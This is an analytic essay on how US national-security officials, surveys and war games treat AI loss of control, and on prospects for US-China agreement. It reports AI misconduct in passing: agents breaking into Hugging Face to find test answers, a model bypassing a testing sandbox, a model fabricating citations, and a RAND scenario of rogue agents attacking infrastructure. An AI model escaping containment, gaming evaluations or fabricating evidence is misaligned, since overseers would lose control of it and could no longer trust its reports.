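Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive, had helped lead the negotiations with Anthropic. On 10 September he told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity, according to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. He attributed the reaction to fear of data centres and of change, "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet".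 He said the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could reduce the harm.

Michael's remark about fear explains why a warning might spread, but people who fear change can still be right about AI. His point about the market is stronger, since customers do avoid products that fail. The Pentagon is a very large customer and could reward companies whose models are easier to control. But the strategy names only two primary criteria for buying models, quick delivery of new versions and objectivity, so companies that want Pentagon contracts have more reason to compete on those than on control.

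He may have other reasons that he did not give in a conference speech. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports his view that the department has historically used too little AI. For an official who has watched the Pentagon adopt technology slowly for years, delay is the familiar failure, while an AI escaping control is hypothetical.

Michael repeated the same day that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk. He said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company and would move the rest by the end of September. He wanted software that the armed forces could use "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". Unlike Coxon, who worried about a machine that could refuse everyone, Michael thought an AI company could endanger national security if it could refuse the armed forces.

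### The Chinese ship

Eight days after Michael's speech, CNN reported that an AI mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report had circulated claiming that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

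*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite this conclusion in the military's usual format for intelligence, so the mistake reached other officers in a form they were used to trusting. Aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were preparing to board by the time officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

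CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The report may have been entirely false, though CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The claim about almost starting a war is a guess about how China would have reacted. China might only have protested, but an armed boarding during a nearby war would have been a serious risk to take because of a chatbot's mistake.

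Accounts also differ on who made the mistake. Schuler attributes it to the chatbot, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says the analyst misidentified the material. Both probably contributed, since the chatbot gave a wrong answer and the analyst relied on it too heavily, passing it on without adequate checking.

CNAS uses older cases to distinguish misalignment from ordinary unreliability. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. This was unreliability, because the Patriot was not pursuing a different goal. Improving an unreliable system generally makes it safer, but a targeting system that has learned to pursue the wrong targets becomes more dangerous as it gets better at finding them.

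CNAS warns that training can teach a model to produce analysis that only looks rigorous, and it cites tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5 made up facts and citations although its own reasoning contradicted them. The ship incident would look like misalignment if the chatbot's logs showed that it had known the evidence was weak and hidden this, but nothing in CNN's account suggests that it did.

The Pentagon could catch errors in AI-written intelligence by labelling it clearly and having a second analyst check the original sources. Those checks would also help against a misaligned model, but less reliably, because such a model might tailor what it leaves out to the reviewer.

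The incident still counts against the emphasis on speed in the Navy's new strategy, which measures success by "Mean Time to Effect", the time between collecting data and responding to it. Closer checking, which takes time, stopped the boarding. Based on The Decoder's description of the measure, boarding the wrong ship quickly would have improved the score.

### The office for responsible AI

CNN also found that the armed forces and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI output. The Pentagon adopted five principles in 2020 that should help, including that its AI be reliable, traceable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is close to what alignment researchers want.

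The Pentagon calls its method for applying these principles Responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined it in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The GAO notes that the Pentagon devised Responsible AI both to make AI safe and to speed up its adoption, on the theory that officers will use a system sooner if they trust it.

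The Pentagon's AI oversight office has too few people to do its job properly. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI that month. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete. The working council that is supposed to resolve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told auditors that they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

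The armed services and defence agencies carry out much of the plan themselves, so the three people in the central office are not the only ones checking the Pentagon's AI. Much of the neglect also began before Hegseth's strategy, and some of it before he took office. Even a fully staffed office might not test for deception or resistance to shutdown, since Responsible AI covers much else. But the Pentagon is unlikely to be ready for such problems if it cannot staff the office that handles more familiar ones.

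The office has also moved down the hierarchy. It belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's department also runs the Barrier Removal Board, so he oversees both the staff who are meant to ask for more testing and the board that can waive it.

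Hegseth kept the name Responsible AI but changed its emphasis. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he wrote about removing political bias and companies' limits on use. Defense One summed up the strategy in its headline, *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

The GAO recommended that the Pentagon fill the staffing gap and define how often the council meets and what its members do. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

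### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It also requires testing and senior review for many new autonomous weapons. It does not ban such weapons, so the limit Anthropic wanted would have gone further.

The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023. Later that year Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, said that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", according to Joint Base San Antonio. She was denying the trade-off between speed and reliability that Hegseth later accepted. Each of them is right about some systems. An unsafe weapon may be worse than none, as Hicks's view implies, but the military may be much better off with an imperfect translation tool than without one.

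It is uncertain how much force the directive still has. Hegseth did not mention the directive in his strategy, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with it. Because the directive is a department policy and not a statute, the Barrier Removal Board can presumably waive parts of it. Senior officials could still choose to require a full review of a particular weapon, but their instructions favour speed.

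### What Congress has asked for

A statute would be harder for the board to get around. In the defence authorization act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, with AGI as part of its subject. This gave AGI a formal place in defence planning, which it does not have in Hegseth's strategy. But studying AGI does not commit the Pentagon to caution, because the committee could look for ways to keep control of an AGI or for ways to get one first. It is unclear what the committee has done so far.

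The act for 2027 was still pending on 22 October 2026, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to use the act to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. The centre is a liberal think tank, so its support for these protections is weak evidence of what hawks think.

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, ranks beating China in AI above every other contest. In October he and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million and meet other conditions.

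Those companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and how they protect those weights. They would also have to report cases in which their models had evaded safeguards or acted autonomously without a prompt, much as they might report an employee suspected of spying.

Banks and Gillibrand seem to want the bill for different reasons. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were trying to steal American technology and that the Pentagon needed to be able to "stop insider threats". Gillibrand said the Pentagon was moving to deploy very powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". Like export controls, the bill can appeal both to hawks who think only about Chinese spies and to legislators who worry about AI itself. But it would also make American companies disclose how their own models misbehave, which export controls don't require.

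Judging by the bill's reporting deadlines, its sponsors seem to consider national-security incidents more urgent than worrying behaviour by a model. A company would have 72 hours to report an incident such as the theft of model weights, but seven days to report worrying behaviour. The seven days would start only when the company finds that the behaviour is material, and a company eager to keep its contract might delay that finding. The bill's safety guidance would be voluntary.

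If the bill passes, the Pentagon would learn more about misaligned models than it does now. Michael or his successor would still have to decide whether to stop using one, perhaps in wartime and with no replacement ready.

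## What surveys and exercises show about national-security professionals

Mark Beall, Jim Mitre and the others who warn publicly that AGI could escape control may not be typical of their profession. One way to find out is to ask their colleagues in private. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 people who work on or study national security more than 70 questions about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding limits on advanced AI, supported the survey and was a partner in the project.

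### Who answered

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to anyone who finished. Sixteen people answered in interviews and the rest online. Participants chose from lists, ranked dangers, gave probabilities and dates, and commented in their own words.

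About 87% of the respondents had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years of service. Nearly a quarter of this group had served for 20 years or more. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior National Security Council staff.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in the Nextgov story *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* that nearly half the respondents had served in the Defense Department. That figure, 47%, counts only people with government experience, so the share of all respondents is about 41%, or roughly 45 people. By the same measure, 36% had worked at the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President.

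### Timelines and loss of control

The median respondent's best guess was that AI would match human knowledge and intelligence in every field by 2032, and 80% expected this by 2035. The AI experts surveyed in 2023, before three years of rapid progress, gave a 50% chance of something similar by 2047. The median date for artificial superintelligence (ASI) was 2038, though 20 people thought AGI would never lead to it. Some rejected the exercise, including one who wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy."

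The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so there was no consensus. But few respondents dismissed the idea, since 87% put the chance at 10% or higher.

The Institute for Security and Technology has sometimes overstated this result. Its press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) says that 33% "expected" AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected it. Someone who sees a 33% chance of an event expects it not to happen. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as saying at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, though most were not.

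Respondents were less worried about mass death than about loss of control. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. If the same people answered both questions, roughly a quarter of them must have put the chance of loss of control at a third or more but did not see at least a 10% chance of such a catastrophe.

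Respondents may have been picturing an AI agent that escapes and does limited damage, or people gradually coming to depend on AI. Several wrote about such dependence, and one worried about "what human skills atrophied" as people handed work over. But according to the press release, the question was about AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which makes the gap harder to explain.

They also split evenly on whether there would be reliable warning signs before AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Several added that the government had no procedure for acting on a warning.

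### The risk they expect and the risk they would accept

IST's best-known finding comes from comparing two answers. Respondents chose a range for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, and a range for the chance they thought society should tolerate to lead the world in AI.

Fifty-six people gave concrete answers about both the chance of catastrophe and the highest chance they would accept. Of these, 45% put their estimate in a higher range than their limit, as would an official who thought the chance was 7% but would accept no more than 2%. Another 16% chose the same range for both, and 39% expected less risk than they would accept. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add the first two figures and conclude that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

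The 16% who chose the same range for both answers should not count for much, because they may still be within their limit. Someone who expects a 2% risk and would accept 4%, for example, picks the range from 1% to 5% both times. The caption to one of the survey's charts says that "most experts" put the risk above their threshold, but the firmer figure is 45%, which is not a majority.

Half the respondents are also missing from the comparison. About a quarter of those asked to set a limit said they were too uncertain, and others presumably gave no estimate of the risk. The 61% is 34 of the 56 people compared. If the other 55 had answered, the figure for the whole group could have been anywhere from 31% to 80%. Even a random sample of 56 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and this sample was not random.

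Still, about 25 people with unusual experience of government think the risk of AI killing 10 million people is higher than they would accept for the sake of American leadership. This is a serious concern, even if nobody knows how many of their colleagues share it.

Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe does not necessarily mean believing that AI will be misaligned, since a terrorist could cause one by using an obedient model to make a virus. Respondents feared misuse most. When they ranked AI's threats to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, while 39% included humans gradually ceding agency to AI, the listed option closest to loss of control.

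### Speed, autonomy and red lines

Although many respondents thought the risk was too high, as a group they did not clearly favour slowing down. Of those surveyed, 38% wanted an even balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29% leaned towards speed or strongly prioritised it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed towards caution, but the difference is about three people.

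They have not published how the people who considered the risk too high answered this question. Some of these people may have chosen speed because they expected China to race anyway, and others may think better testing would cut the risk without much delay.

Respondents had a clearer view of what kind of AI to build. Only 10% would give priority to systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Raja Krishnamoorthi described AGI to the House China committee in similar terms, as a general system that can act without human intervention. Narrow systems with high autonomy and general systems with low autonomy each got 28%, and systems that are neither general nor autonomous got 22%. The low support for general, autonomous systems is the survey's best evidence that the US-China commission's proposed race to AGI would not have been popular with these professionals, though the question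 did not cover what they would want if China were building such a system.

They agreed most about nuclear weapons:

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not control nuclear command and communications by itself | 89% |
| AI may not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
| AI may not conduct cyber operations by itself | 67% |
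| AI may not escalate an operation by itself | 65% |
| AI may not use lethal force without human authorization | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Majorities supported even the two least popular red lines, which resemble the limits Anthropic wanted in its Pentagon contract. But an official can favour a limit on autonomous weapons and still think that Congress or the president should set it, so most respondents did not necessarily side with Anthropic.

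Red lines restrict what people may delegate to AI, so they work better against careless commanders than against a misaligned system that ignores the limits or misleads the person making the decision.

Respondents had the most confidence in testing, which roughly three-quarters rated as effective against catastrophic risks, but many doubted that the government could do it. Cybersecurity Dive highlights the complaint that officials lack their own benchmarks and so have to take companies' claims "on faith rather than measurement". The Pentagon's AI oversight office, which has three people, probably faces the same problem.

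Forty-two people, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered a separate section on that field. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace, and nearly half said that whether they could would depend entirely on how the system had been built.

### Whether the respondents are hawks

The survey had no question that would identify a hawk. A retired general who wants to beat China and a career arms-control diplomat would both count as national-security professionals. Technology or technology policy was a main area of expertise for 55% of respondents, compared with 35% for defence and weapons and 28% for diplomacy.

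Their opinions also don't show whether they are hawks. They ranked the danger that enemy AI would erode American technological superiority third among the risks of military AI, as hawks might. But 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms-control agreements on AI weapons, and 10% were opposed. Supporting such agreements doesn't rule out being a hawk, since Beall wants both a treaty on AGI and a victory over China. Hawks and doves could also both agree with the 54% who thought AI would make escalation between the United States and China more likely, while 7% thought it would make escalation less likely.

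The group also isn't representative of the national-security workforce. About 93% of them had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they probably oversampled people who consider AI important. Officers who buy trucks or plan ship repairs had little chance of being invited. They might worry less about AGI because they rarely think about it, or more because they have seen how software fails.

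It is also unknown whether answers differed by party or branch of the armed forces. The background questions covered expertise, government service and the agencies people had worked for, but apparently not their politics. Breaking down the results by branch would leave only a handful of people in each group. The think tank could still start by comparing former Pentagon staff with everyone else.

Some of the answers may be out of date, because the survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili is sure that the summer's incidents would have influenced the results. They probably would have made respondents more worried, but nobody has repeated the survey.

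### How the funder and the wording might matter

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had an interest in the AI Risk Barometer's outcome. It organised the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), published before the questionnaire was written, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute already wanted to "align policy with the scale of the risks ahead".

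None of this shows that the funder changed the findings. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Staff from the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in this kind of survey, helped with the questions and co-wrote the results. The report also includes comments that the campaigners would dislike, such as a complaint that leaders had "focused too much on the risk".

The choice of questions probably matters more. Arthur Compton's risk limit for the first atomic test inspired the project, so respondents had to weigh a catastrophe against "the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership". Benefits sound like something a country could do without, and a hawk might accept more risk if the alternative were Chinese domination.

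The retired official who would accept a 2% risk for the benefits of leadership might accept 10% to stop China from getting a decisive advantage. The official's 7% estimate would then be within the limit, even though the official's view of how dangerous AI is hadn't changed. Giving each version of the question to half the respondents would show how much of the 61% depends on the wording.

More than a third of respondents said they were extremely concerned about the lack of international norms for military AI, but none gave the top score to any other diplomatic risk on the list. That is possible but surprising in a group that disagreed so widely elsewhere, so the result seems to need checking.

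### What foreign-policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank and membership organisation, surveyed a larger group in 2026. Brandt and Segal summarise 350 foreign-policy experts' predictions for 2035 in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. The questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, names a different funder, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and promises respondents anonymity.

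The council was mainly interested in who would have power over AI, so its results cannot confirm IST's figures on loss of control, but they do support IST respondents' low opinion of government. Only 5% of the council's experts expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented. Three-quarters thought companies and other non-state actors would gain leverage over governments.

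The professionals were divided over how many actors would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. About 46% expected only a few, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. The answer matters to anyone who wants to race, because if the 54% are right, an American lead over China would not decide who has powerful AI, and one careful developer could not prevent an accident elsewhere.

More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. The history of nuclear safety gives this political prediction some support, since flights of armed bombers ended only after the crash at Thule. But waiting for an accident is a poor plan for AGI, which might not allow a second chance.

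### RAND's exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises come a little closer than a questionnaire can to showing what people would do in an emergency. Ten to 16 players act as senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser asks them what the president should do. They have two hours and no time to prepare. Girven, of RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

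*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on an exercise with a scenario close to what China hawks fear. In it, by Girven's account, China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company says it already has AGI and asks Washington for immediate support. Across six runs, players wanted a credible way to verify such technical claims. Without one, a president might fund a race because of a company's exaggeration.

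Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, is about loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The officials came from the Pentagon, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and other departments. Most of them played in the fourth run, where all 11 players had government experience, so the first three runs are better evidence of how analysts think than of how officials do.

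The players first learn of a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, intelligence agencies confirm that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

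Smith and colleagues do not say whom each group blamed first. They do report that every group discussed the likely culprit, and they sum up the issue with two questions: who did this, and was China involved? The answer determined almost everything else:

- If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
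- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

Players recognised that they could not mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the best response in the second. In the game, players eventually learned for certain who was to blame, but a real AI might hide its origins or make its attack look Chinese. Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening defences for military communications.

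Once they knew AI was responsible, all four groups called for international cooperation, including with China. They wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for such an emergency. They still worried about China, and asked for ways to deter it and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. They also wanted to attack the AI and suggested options ranging from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but were unsure what would work.

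The exercise doesn't measure how likely its players think loss of control is, because the scenario assumes it. Its funding calls for the same caution as IST's, since RAND's donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

The players' requests afterwards are more informative. They wanted faster analysis of AI models, backup systems for food, finance and health care, secure communications, and ways to shut down selected machines. Some discussed requiring physical off switches in robots and other networked products. Smith and colleagues' list of desired capabilities and plans does not include slowing the development of frontier AI or making developers prove they can control it. This is partly because the players' task was to manage a crisis that had already begun. But in every run, at least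 some players argued the country would need to develop more AI quickly to defend itself.

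## Whether loss of control can be a subject of agreement with China

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wished that Washington and Beijing had set up a private channel before the crisis began. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create one for AI incidents, and in November Donald Trump returned from China talking about "joint guardrails". Hawks who distrust Beijing now had to decide whether to distrust it even on a danger that both countries face.

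### The shared interest

An AI that nobody controls threatens both the United States and China. One that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou or California could attack American power grids as easily as Chinese ones. Each government therefore benefits when the other keeps control of its own AI, even if the two compete in everything else.

The United States and the Soviet Union reasoned this way about nuclear accidents. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they agreed to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Both kept building warheads. Richard Danzig proposed similar cooperation, in which the United States would help its opponents keep control of their technology.

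The comparison has limits. In 1971 both governments owned the weapons and knew where they were, but private companies build most frontier AI, so a government might learn of an AI's escape only when a company reports it. Safety knowledge is also harder to share without harm, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product, and perhaps a better weapon.

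How much the United States would risk depends on what it agreed to:

| Possible agreement | What the United States could lose if China cheated |
|---|---|
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Very little, except a warning it had counted on |
| An exchange of methods for keeping AI under control | Technical knowledge that could improve Chinese models |
| Human approval of major military action | Speed in combat, if only American forces waited for approval |
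| A limit on how capable AI may become | Its lead |

Hawks usually argue against the last of these, and their objections are much weaker against the first.

### Cheating and verification

China might sign a limit on AI and then keep developing it in secret. If AGI is as decisive as some hawks believe, a country that cheated successfully could dominate everyone who kept their word. The usual reply is that a secret project can escape control too, so China would be endangering itself. That risk should deter a government that thinks losing control is likely, but it will do little to deter one that puts the chance at 5%, because such a government would expect to gain more from racing than from restraint.

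To enforce an agreement, inspectors only have to be likely to catch a cheat before it benefits from cheating. This weakens the related objection that nobody could verify compliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. They have a 72% chance of finding it in time if it needs a year to produce a dangerous lead, but only a 27% chance if it needs three months. Very fast progress in AI, which is the best reason to want an agreement, would therefore also make one harder to enforce.

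Inspectors would probably start with computing power. RAND has proposed a "Freedom of Action" strategy for superintelligence (summarised in *Import AI 473*, Clark 2026). It wants the United States to develop ways to see what frontier AI exists at home and abroad, including the computing behind it, and technology to verify potential agreements. The strategy is partly meant to secure American advantage, so a hawk could fund these tools before deciding whether to sign an agreement.

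Enforcing export controls requires some of the same information as checking an agreement. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. To enforce that rule, officials have to find out who is renting. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four days later that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they tried to build their own supply. If they succeed, American officials will find it harder to count China's chips and to check a future agreement.

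A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions is even harder to verify. An inspector could watch a missile crew approve a launch during an exercise, but the crew's commanders could install different software the next day. Whether a government keeps the promise depends almost entirely on how much it wants to keep command of its own weapons, and most governments want this very much.

### Who would be slowed down

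Hawks also suspect that talk of risk is a way to slow the leader while China catches up. Officials in Beijing, in turn, see calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back and have dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering," according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic. *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026) says in its headline that the two countries "each see the other as the problem."

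Both suspicions can be reasonable, because they apply to different kinds of limit. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first. If American models reached it six months before Chinese ones, the American lead would be gone six months later. A freeze on computing power would instead disadvantage China, because it would preserve an American advantage that China is trying to overcome. Negotiators would have to combine limits so that each side gave up a similar amount, and nobody knows how to measure that well.

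A danger may be real even if someone has a motive to exaggerate it. Anthropic might benefit from a slower race and Beijing from a faster one, but neither motive changes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. This objection also hardly applies to an incident channel, because the channel does not slow anyone down.

### What Chinese officials write about losing control

Chinese regulators had been writing about loss of control for nine months when Thomas Mahnken told the House China committee in June 2025 that he doubted anyone in China was having a similar conversation about AI risks. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework drawn up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI would acquire outside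 resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

The regulator published an expanded version a year later. It described AI making a sudden "leap" in intelligence and then gathering resources, and it added "preventing loss of control" to the framework's principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. A third version followed in September 2026. Thorbecke reports that it describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control.

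In May 2026 the regulator issued joint guidelines for AI agents, telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but China has not proposed, as Anthropic has, putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

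Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July that AI should "always remain under human control". The Hugging Face break-in became public soon afterwards, and on 24 July the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, carried a commentary on it by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI that may escape control?"). It compares OpenAI's agents to a student who climbs out of an examination room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of completely losing control of AI at 10% to 20%, and that Yann LeCun thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that a growing number of people see the risk as real rather than science fiction.

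The commentary also has a political use. Zhong blames the break-in on an American approach that leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety. Zhong also objects to countries that define national security too broadly, presumably with export controls in mind. A hawk could read the commentary as propaganda with a safety theme.

The article that *Qiushi* itself published on 16 November is harder to read that way. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. This is a warning about misalignment, and it describes the same runaway process that Leopold Aschenbrenner made central to the American case for racing. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative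 Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* is written mainly for party officials, so the article's main purpose was probably not to impress foreigners.

Still, jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may see the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that the article does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand the key phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

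Other evidence suggests that concern in China has limits. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for stronger AI security, but the risk Chen described was that advanced American models could damage China's critical infrastructure, which is security in the sense familiar to American hawks. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks Americans were debating. Xu suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up to "also feel the risks", but acknowledged a need for balance.

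Chinese laboratories are working towards the red line that Mark Beall described to Congress. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, the people building Chinese AI may be less worried than the officials writing about it.

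China has had at least one warning of its own. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a British AI Security Institute testing sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems.

The claim that Beijing ignores the danger is out of date. A hawk could more plausibly argue that Beijing takes loss of control seriously but will not slow down to prevent it, which also fairly describes Washington. Two governments in that position are unlikely to agree on a limit to capability, but they could still agree to warn each other.

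### From Biden and Xi to Trump and Xi

The first agreement between the two countries' leaders on human control covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to keep that decision under human control. They also stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They did not provide for inspections or define human control.

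It was nevertheless a sensible place to start, because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so neither gave up anything he valued. For the same reason, the statement is weak evidence that China would accept a limit it disliked.

Trump was at first reluctant to go further. Just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the summit Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both men had rejected calls from inside the American AI industry to slow down.

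The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the plan for a channel, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November. Thorbecke doubts that a channel for reporting incidents will achieve much. During the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, the Pentagon's Chinese counterparts declined its call on a crisis line. A channel also carries news of an accident only after it has happened. Thorbecke would rather see companies and researchers exchange information directly, but hawks who worry about Chinese spies in American laboratories would probably object to that even more than to a channel.

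Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump told the other leaders AI's risks needed careful management, but the United States would resist measures that stifled AI's development. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that after seeing Xi, Trump told NBC that at least some minimal guardrails would be good, and that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimal" meant. The next day he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

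### Two records of one meeting

The American and Chinese accounts differ in substance. Bessent gave the fullest American account in a CNBC interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website.

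| Subject | Trump and Bessent | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
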